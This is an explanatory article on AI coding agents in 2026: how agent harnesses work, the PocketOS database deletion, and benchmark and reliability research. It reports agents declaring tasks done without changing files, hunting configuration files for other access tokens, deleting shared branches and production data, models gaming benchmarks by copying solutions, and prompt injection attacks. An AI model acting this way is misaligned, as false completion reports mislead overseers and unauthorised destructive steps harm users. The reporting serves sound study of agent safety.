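# AI coding agents in production: reliability, failures and responsibility

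## How a coding agent works and who supplies its parts

A coding agent is a program that writes and operates software on a user's instructions. It pairs a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with ordinary software that can run commands on a computer. The model outputs a command or a file edit, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model outputs a closing message instead of another command. A coding agent can therefore delete a folder that a chatbot could only suggest deleting. The most widely used products in 2026 include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

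Developers call the software around the model the "harness". It consists of the model's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools the model may call, any memory that lasts between sessions, the permission rules, and the loop that runs all of these.

### One task from request to report

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through OpenAI's harness. A developer asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a project. Before that request, the harness inserts general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask first, and the name of the current folder. It then sends all of this to the model as the prompt.

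The model cannot act directly on the developer's machine. It returns text, which is either a message for the user or a request for a tool. Here it requests that the shell, the tool for running typed commands, run `cat README.md` to print the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model can then use the file's contents to request an edit. A single job may take hundreds of such rounds. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool request, in this case a line reporting that the diagram has been added, and the user gets control back.

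Nothing in this loop checks that the closing message is true. The model writes it from whatever the prompt contains at that point. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recounts a practitioner's report of an agent that inherited a task list from an earlier attempt. Nearly every item was ticked, although the earlier attempt had changed no files. The agent ticked the remaining items, also without changing any files, and declared the task complete. This is one anecdote, but the loop makes it easy to understand, because the prompt contained a list of mostly ticked items and no command output that contradicted it.

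Prompts also have a maximum length. Bolin explains that when a Codex session grows too long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. A restriction the user typed at the start then reaches the model only if the shorter version preserves it.

Some of an agent's rules are only sentences in the prompt. The harness or the operating system enforces others, for example through a sandbox, where commands that reach outside a set area fail. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and external tools that the user adds must enforce their own limits. Jarmak uses "blast radius" to mean everything that one mistake can reach before a further step needs fresh authorisation. Credentials, file permissions and network routes determine the blast radius. A warning in the prompt may make a mistake less likely, but it doesn't limit what the mistake can reach.

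### The four parties

| Party | Examples | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Anthropic, OpenAI | The model's training and the service that runs it |
| Tool vendor | Cursor, Replit | The harness, including its permission rules and default settings |
| Infrastructure provider | Railway, Amazon Web Services | The types of credential on offer, what happens when a delete command arrives, the backup service |
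| Deployer | The developer or company that sets the agent to work | The task, the agent's access, where credentials lie, any separate copies of the data |

The model developer, agent maker, hosting provider and customer can be four separate companies. When an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS in April 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry lists Anthropic as the source of the model, Cursor as the source of the agent, Railway as the host and PocketOS as the customer.

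Often one company holds several roles. Anthropic and OpenAI each train models and sell a coding agent. Google trains the Gemini models, sells an agent called Antigravity and rents out servers through Google Cloud. Different companies can also fill these roles for a single agent. Customers can run Claude Code through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so the company that serves the model may not be the one that trained it. Codex users can change the model's address in the settings to connect OpenAI's harness to any service with a compatible interface.

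The split affects what each company can see. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that when customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the company cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same job. It can follow a session from start to finish in Claude Code, its own product. A model provider may therefore process a delete command from a customer's agent without knowing what task it belongs to.

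Jarmak argues that responsibility for damage caused by a coding agent should go to whoever could have authorised, changed, stopped or reversed the action, and had the information, tools and time to do so. After an incident, organisations often assign it to the engineer who clicked "approve" or happened to be on call, who may have had none of these. Jarmak supports this principle with responsibility theory and interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. That is thin evidence about software teams, but the principle is practical to apply to any incident.

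### Production, tokens and backups

Software companies usually run at least two copies of a system. Production is the live copy that customers use. Staging is where developers try changes first, so that a mistake there wastes only time. This protection works only if the two are separate. If one credential gives access to both, an agent working on staging can damage production by using a single wrong identifier.

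The credential is typically an API token. An API is the interface through which programs send commands to a service, and the token is a secret string that lets anyone who holds it send them. The service checks whether the token is valid and what it permits, but it cannot check why a command was sent.

A token's scope is what it gives access to. Railway, which hosts customers' applications and databases, offers three types of token, described in its *Public API* documentation. An account token gives access to everything the user can access, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one environment (such as staging) within one project. Railway advises customers to choose the narrowest type that does the job. If a developer saves an account token in a file for some unrelated purpose, any agent that can read the file can use the token.

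If a deletion goes through, recovery depends on backups. According to Railway's *Backups* page, customers can make them by hand or on a schedule, and Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. An ordinary backup restores the data as it stood when the backup was made, so any changes made later are lost. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery for Postgres, a common database program. This also archives the log of changes, so an operator can restore the database to any moment the archive covers.

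A backup is of little use if the agent can delete it along with the original data. Jarmak recommends that no credential within the agent's reach allow it to delete or rewrite backups, or shorten how long the provider keeps them. The agent may still need to see when the last backup succeeded, but read-only access is enough for that.

The hosting company's own backups do not cover every kind of data loss. In a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer asked for a backup copy after losing production data to a database command that deletes a whole group of tables. The reply distinguished this from the deletion of a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, for which Railway maintains safeguards. Customers who want protection against commands run inside the database need to arrange backups for it.

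### Capability, reliability and operational safety

People who call a coding agent "good" may mean that it is capable, reliable or operationally safe. Capability is whether it can do a task at all. Reliability is whether it does the task every time. An agent that completes a nightly job nine times in ten is capable of the job but will still fail about three nights a month. Operational safety is whether the agent avoids damaging files, accounts and systems that the task doesn't require it to change.

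An agent can deliver exactly what the user asked for and do harm in the process. *AgentS4D* (Zhou et al., 2026) is a benchmark that measures task completion and harm separately. It contains 328 cases, each made by planting one risk in one of 76 ordinary workplace tasks. Every task has a folder of files and a product to deliver. Each case keeps the original task's authorised goal and completion test, and adds its own test that looks for evidence of an unsafe act.

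Jarmak reports the results of 6,560 runs across 20 pairings of harness and model. The agent did something unsafe in 68% of runs, and in 66% of runs it did so and also completed the task. Someone who inspected only the finished work would therefore have accepted about 97% of the unsafe runs. Because the researchers planted a risk in every case, these figures don't show how often agents do harm in ordinary use. Safety also varied between pairings, which is a reason to test the harness and model together.

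### Why an agent takes a harmful action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts dangerous actions by cause and draws examples from a log of incidents inside the company.

The first cause is overeagerness, in which the agent takes a step towards completing the user's task that the user did not authorise. In one case an agent hit a login error and, without asking, searched configuration files for other tokens it might use. Another agent, asked to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a code base), issued a command to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. Such steps are hard to catch because they look like sensible problem-solving.

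An agent can also misjudge what a command affects. It may treat a shared resource as a disposable test copy, or someone else's branch as its own.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in a file, web page or other material that the agent reads. The loop makes the attack possible because the harness adds each command's output to the same prompt that holds the user's request. The model may then follow the hostile text as if it were part of that request.

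The remaining possibility is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic tests for this before each release and writes that it does not currently see it in practice. This is a developer's statement about its own models, but it is consistent with the company's log, where all the examples are of agents trying to complete the user's task.

Overeagerness can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. When one user told an agent to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent may have made an unauthorised guess or been wrong about whose job it was. Anthropic's automatic check is meant to block the command in either case, but the distinction matters more for responsibility. If the agent mistook production for staging because someone had given them confusing names, the deployer could have prevented the error. The model provider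 and the tool vendor should correct an agent's tendency to use any access token it can reach.

### How people use coding agents in 2026

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. In *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% reported using agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Claude Code had the largest share of developers, at 39%, followed by GitHub Copilot at 21%, Codex at 16% and Cursor at 12%. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that the same respondents estimated that agents write about 47% of their code without human involvement, although only about 22% leave more than 80% of their code to agents.

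Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives a lower figure. Of 1,100 people who answered in late April, 59% used agents at work at all, up from 31% the year before. The survey had a separate answer for AI tools that do not act autonomously, and 16% chose it, which may explain part of the gap. Public code also suggests heavy use. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a small firm's tracker, found signs of agent use in 32.5% of sampled pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer reviews before merging) on the code-sharing site GitHub, in data through late September.

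Sources differ on how much freedom users give these agents. In the Stack Overflow survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% said they block system changes they have not approved. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, across some 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and the model made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Over those months, the share of sessions spent operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. This is the work most likely to bring an agent into contact with production.

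Anthropic found that the median stretch of unattended work lasted around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so at least some of them were watching the work even when they no longer approved each step.

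In August 2026 Anthropic began to make an automatic check the default on several of its subscription plans, replacing the permission prompt that a user must answer before the tool runs a command. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting with permission prompts turned off entirely. Anthropic now says it is practical to leave its newer models running for hours on large tasks. Its study of 400,000 sessions covered only interactive use, in which a person sends the agent instructions. Anthropic says that agents running without a person account for a substantial share of activity, which it has not yet measured.

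## SWE-bench Verified: what a passed test shows

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that companies have used to compare AI models since August 2024. A model's score is the share of tasks it solves. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 95.0% for its model Claude Fable 5, according to figures collected by R&D World (2026). This is good evidence that the model can make small repairs to well-known software. It does not establish that a maintainer would accept those repairs, or that an agent would make them without damaging anything else.

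### From a GitHub issue to a pass or a fail

Every task began as a GitHub issue, a bug report or request about one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's maintainers resolved the issue by merging a pull request that contained a fix and some new tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It edits the code without seeing the tests.

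A grading program then runs two groups of tests on the edited code. The first group failed on the old code and passed with the human fix, so it checks whether the agent has solved the problem. The second group passed both before and after the human fix, so it checks whether the agent has broken something that used to work. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

One task comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user reported that its function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, which the function should turn into a formula. The code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The issue contains the input, the failing line and the error message. An agent has to find the function, work out why this input reaches that line with no value set, and correct the code. The hidden test runs `kernS` on the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1).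 OpenAI's reviewers gave this task the best possible marks for both the clarity of the issue and the fit of the test.

A pass here shows that this one formula no longer crashes and that the selected older tests still pass. Other formulas might still crash, and the edit might be unreadable or have broken a part of SymPy that those tests don't reach. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They cite other researchers who ran whole test suites and found that some passing patches (sets of edits) had broken something elsewhere.

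Most of the tasks are about as small as this one. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. According to Brand and Denain, the human fixes in the quickest group change five lines on average. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

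In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how project maintainers judge patches that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks.

The AI-written patches came from existing benchmark runs of five models: three versions of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them as pull requests on GitHub. They accepted each one or requested changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to find out whether the tests were rejecting good work. The tests had done so for only one of the 27 issues involved.

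METR made allowances for the agents by deleting leftover debugging files from their patches and telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which maintainers would normally expect a contributor to supply.

Maintainers' judgments vary, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human-written patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the average human patch about 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that they often disagreed about minor changes. METR divided every acceptance rate by the 68% baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

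METR's counts imply that about 56% of the models' attempts passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or a little over 30% after adjusting for their own inconsistency. On average, METR found a gap of 24.2 percentage points between the automatic score and the adjusted merge rate, or 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

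The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which mostly takes up other people's time. Some fixed the issue but broke other code, and others passed the tests written for the issue without properly fixing it. The automatic tests missed these last two kinds of error. Such errors can become silent failures, in which the agent reports a wrong result as finished and correct.

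Newer models improved unevenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches with faults in their core function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR treats this as weak evidence because the result changes with the choice of models.

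The study doesn't show that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't revise its patch after feedback, whereas human contributors usually do. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The maintainers also judged old issues without the automatic checks their projects normally run. The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so the figures don't describe the agents people use in late 2026.

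### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Tests can also reject correct work, which is why OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified. It drew the tasks from an older academic benchmark, SWE-bench, and had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them, with three people checking each one. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of those screened. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks explain only part of the rise, because OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty.

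The screening still missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one pull request to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, added a function named `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the hidden tests import it, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them and the tests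 check all three. Models often fixed that issue correctly and still failed. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, though there may be more faulty tasks among those OpenAI didn't audit. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5–10% of the benchmark was faulty.

If those 82 tasks are nearly impossible to solve fairly, scores should level off at around 84%. Claude Fable 5's score of 95.0% leaves about 25 tasks unsolved, so the model must have passed more than 50 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed some of the missing details from the style of the surrounding code. It may also have learned the answers in training, since the projects, issues and fixes are all public.

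OpenAI found direct evidence of such leaks, which researchers call contamination. It used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not specified in the issue, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1.

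OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It had a commercial interest in the change because Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of the benchmark's history. OpenAI's post gives a few examples of faulty tasks and leaked answers, including one from its own model, but not the full set behind its figures, so outsiders can check only part of its case.

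OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than five months. Scale AI's benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

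Overly strict tests and missing requirements make scores too low. Tests that check too little make them too high, because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks. Readers can't tell from the score alone how large these errors are, or whether they cancel out.

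### The benchmarks that replaced it

Newer benchmarks try to grade whole changes the way a maintainer would. For FrontierCode, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. Each task has a list of blocking criteria, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). An agent that fails any of them gets zero for the task. Besides ordinary tests, the grader checks whether the patch changes only what it needs to. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. An AI model judges qualities such as readability.

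One FrontierCode task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same for now, but the lines could end up in different places if someone later changes the function. This patch would pass an ordinary test of the output, but it scores zero on FrontierCode.

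Scores on the two kinds of benchmark are far apart. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, apparently on its 50 hardest tasks. In October 2026 Cognition released a new version of FrontierCode with larger changes and stricter criteria. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra follows with 42.8%, and no other model in the published comparison reaches 30%.

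Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the results. It also keeps the tasks private to prevent leaks, which makes the grading harder for outsiders to check. Artificial Analysis, however, runs the same 132 tasks itself as part of an index described in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The index also includes Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands, and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of questions about existing code.

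Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) takes its tasks from companies' private code, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. It has only ten tasks, so small differences between models' scores mean little, even though each model tried every task eight times.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent must do | Best scores | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Fix issues in Python projects | Claude Fable 5: 95.0% (among models generally available in June 2026) | R&D World |
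| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Write changes that a maintainer would merge | Claude Opus 5.5: 45.5%; GPT-6 Astra: 42.8% | Cognition |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Complete technical jobs through typed commands | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 67.2%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 65.2%; GPT-6.2 Astra: 64.1% | Artificial Analysis |
| Real-SWE | 10 | Change private company code | Claude Fable 5.1: 38.8%; GPT-6 Astra: 33.8% | Specific Labs |

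The percentages are not directly comparable because FrontierCode awards partial credit to patches that pass the blocking criteria, while the other three report the share of tasks solved. The FrontierCode and Real-SWE results also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. That test used Epoch's own work tasks and was not specific to coding.

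The replacements are changing quickly. Since May 2026 Artificial Analysis has dropped two benchmarks from its index and moved from version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench to version 4.1. The latest version corrects tests that rejected valid solutions and makes cheating harder. An agent now gets zero if it edits the test files, writes its own result into the grader's records or fetches a published solution. Few other coding benchmarks penalise an agent for how it reached its result.

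### What the tests leave out

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) observes that a benchmark usually starts with a well-formed task and ends when the hidden tests pass. Development at a company starts earlier, with incomplete requirements, and continues through security review, deployment and use by customers. The benchmark therefore misses much of what can go wrong with a coding agent.

OpenAI deliberately removed vague requests from SWE-bench Verified, after its reviewers flagged 38.3% of the original tasks as underspecified. This made the benchmark a fairer test of programming, but the screening would also have removed a request such as "clean up old branches", which requires an agent to work out what the user has authorised as well as how to do it.

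FrontierCode and Real-SWE leave more for the agent to infer. FrontierCode also limits which files a patch may change, which partly tests whether the agent stays within its task. But this limit applies only to the finished patch, so an agent could search the machine for access tokens while working and still meet it.

The agent usually works on a disposable copy of the project that contains no customer data or colleagues' unfinished work. There is no production system, so the agent has no credentials for one. Real-SWE comes closer to working conditions by giving agents imitations of services such as Amazon Web Services. In one task, the agent must repair a billing program so that it contacts either the test version or the production version of a tax service, depending on the customer's account. Choosing the wrong version is a wrong-target error, which can destroy data in real use. In the benchmark,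 the error can make the agent fail the task but can't result in a false tax filing, because both versions are imitations.

The score also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that leaves a bug in place gets zero, and so does one that deletes the whole project. An agent that fixes the bug but damages something the tests don't cover still gets a full score. Most of the unsafe runs in the AgentS4D experiments would have passed in the same way.

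Caution can lower a score. These benchmarks generally have no user to answer questions, so an agent that stops to ask before an irreversible step fails. Artificial Analysis also gives zero to attempts that end when a model refuses to continue on safety grounds. This scoring is reasonable for measuring completed work, but a developer choosing an agent for a production database would want to know how often it stops to ask.

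## Repeated runs and different tools: what a single score leaves out

A headline benchmark score usually comes from running each task once in one harness. Even METR's study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches gave each agent a single attempt. A developer will run the agent many times, often in a different harness, and results can vary between runs and between harnesses. Because language models are partly random, the same request can produce a working patch one day and a broken one the next.

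### Two agents that both score 50%

Suppose two agents each solve 50% of a set of tasks. Agent A solves the same half every time, while Agent B has an even chance of solving each task on every run. A is much easier to work with because its user can learn which jobs to give it, whereas B's user has to check everything.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. They run each task several times and record its success rate, p. The measure, called outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

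The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p). The variance is zero if the result never changes and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting that ratio from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

Agent A solves half of the tasks on every run (p = 1) and the rest on none (p = 0). Both values give (2p − 1)² = 1, so A's consistency is 1. Agent B solves each task on half of its runs (p = 0.5), so its consistency is 0. A task that an agent solves nine times in ten contributes 0.64.

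An agent that fails every task also scores 1 for consistency, so the score means little without the success rate. Using only a few runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, B's measured success rate on a task can't be exactly 0.5, and its measured consistency would average 0.2 rather than 0.

### One success in k runs, or k successes

Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k runs succeed is pᵏ. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.9³ = 72.9%.

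Pass@k is the right measure if something can pick out the successful run, such as a thorough test suite that checks three candidate patches. For a job that has to work every night, the chance of success in all k runs matters more. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of completing 30 nightly runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need to succeed 99.65% of the time.

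Both figures can come from the same set of runs. If three of five runs succeed, nine of the ten possible pairs of runs contain at least one success, but only three contain two. The agent therefore scores 90% if one success per pair is enough, and 30% if both runs must succeed. Jarmak advises choosing the measure whose definition of failure fits the intended use.

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, point out that engineers normally run an agent once and need that run to work. They also warn against treating each test in a single run as a separate run when calculating pass@k. An agent that passes four of ten tests has not completed its task, but this mistake gives it a pass@5 of 97.6%.

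Counting passed tests instead of completed tasks can overstate how well an agent performs. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on changes to machine-learning systems. The best agent passed 68.7% of the tests but completed only 31.2% of the tasks.

### The reliability of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

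| Dimension | Question | Test | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Five runs of every task | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Reworded requests, tool faults injected with 20% probability, altered data formats | Most models handle faults and format changes well, but sensitivity to wording varies widely |
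| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Confidence is closer to the average success rate than it was, but often fails to single out the failures |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | A language model checks the log against a list of rules | The newest models break fewer rules, and severe violations are rare |

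The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. They turned off deliberate randomness in a model's output where the model allowed it, so the agents may be less consistent under normal settings. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding and server load.

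Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while reliability improved much less. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. No company's models were clearly more or less reliable than the others', although Claude models were better than most at estimating their own success rate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

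The agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run, but in a different order. A coding agent might edit a login form first in one run and write the form's tests first in another. Both orders can work, but the variation makes the agent's work harder to review and undo.

The finding on predictability matters for any agent that has to decide when to ask for help. If a model reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, its average confidence matches its success rate, but the user can't tell from it which tasks failed. Newer models became better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest were worse.

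Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with an average success rate of 95% must have a consistency of at least 0.81, and at 99% the minimum is 0.96. This partly supports the objection that reliability will improve on its own as models become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

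Neither benchmark tests coding, and the team used only one harness for each. The results are therefore indirect evidence about coding agents, whose failures may follow a different pattern.

### Damage too rare for a test to catch

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. Severity runs from 0.25 for minor violations to 1 for the worst. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that does the worst kind of damage in 1% of tasks.

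Rare damage may not show up in a test. Suppose an agent makes one irrecoverable error per 10,000 tasks on average, such as deleting a database that has no backup. The chance that a 500-task test contains no such error is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. If customers then give the agent 50,000 tasks, the expected number of these errors is five, and the chance of none is below 1%.

A clean result on 500 tasks therefore rules out very little. An agent that made an irrecoverable error once in every 167 tasks would still have a 5% chance of passing. Having a 95% chance of catching the one-in-10,000 error would take about 30,000 tasks. That estimate assumes the test tasks are as dangerous as real ones, but most coding benchmarks contain no production system to damage.

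Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend concentrating tests on the conditions in which serious failures are most likely. For agents, these include corrupted memory, failing tools and targets the agent has no authority to touch. The AgentS4D benchmark takes this approach, but such tests don't show how often dangerous situations arise in ordinary use.

To estimate a failure rate, researchers need to know how much work agents do as well as how often they cause damage. California's records of self-driving car tests list the miles driven and the times a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues show that four companies rank differently on total events than on events per mile. Incident reports about AI agents rarely come with a comparable count of tasks, so the number of reports can't be converted into a failure rate.

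### Wrong patches that look finished

Ordinary mistakes that nobody notices are a more common problem. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using one minimal harness, and compared how often a model submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the hidden tests.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five submissions and no pass |
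| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Public leaderboards report the share of patches that pass, but in daily use, operators rarely have a trustworthy hidden test for each new fix and may see only that the agent finished and returned a patch. By that measure, GPT-5 looks perfect and Gemini looks worst, although Gemini solved more tasks.

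Mehta calls a task a "silent semantic failure" if a model submits a patch in all five runs and none passes. Such tasks account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's, but only 16% of Gemini's. Gemini's failures were easier to spot. On one task, Gemini repeated the same search and read commands until it reached the 250-step limit, without editing anything. A simple check for repeated commands would have caught this.

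The five wrong patches were usually variations on the same mistake. In one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the code silently converted a certain kind of data to another type. The correct fix removes the conversion, but in all five runs Claude kept it and added a warning, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way but took only about seven steps.

On most tasks, a model either passed in all five runs or failed in all five. Repeating a run therefore helps less than the pass@k formula suggests. If every GPT-5 run had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed 82% of the time, but the measured figure was 58%. For Claude, the formula gives 96%, and the measured figure was 74%. Agreement between runs is also poor evidence that a patch is right, because the agent may have misread the task in the same way each time.

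To prevent such misreadings, Mehta tried telling the agent either to explain the bug and its planned fix before editing or to write a failing test first. Neither instruction noticeably changed the share of runs that passed, although the second reduced GPT-5's silent failures from 19 tasks to 16.

In another experiment on ten tasks, Mehta repaired the code before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models edited the correct code in at least 60% of runs, and only GPT-5 often left it alone (40%). The misleading bug report made this a hard test, but outdated bug reports are common in real projects.

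The study may overstate how often the models were wrong. It treats the hidden tests as the standard of correctness, and OpenAI found that many SWE-bench Verified tests reject valid solutions. On the same eight of the 50 tasks, every model failed every run. Mehta says the obvious reading of these tasks is misleading, but some may instead have faulty tests. The study also used a single harness and 50 Python tasks, which is a narrow basis for ranking the models.

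### When a failing run goes wrong

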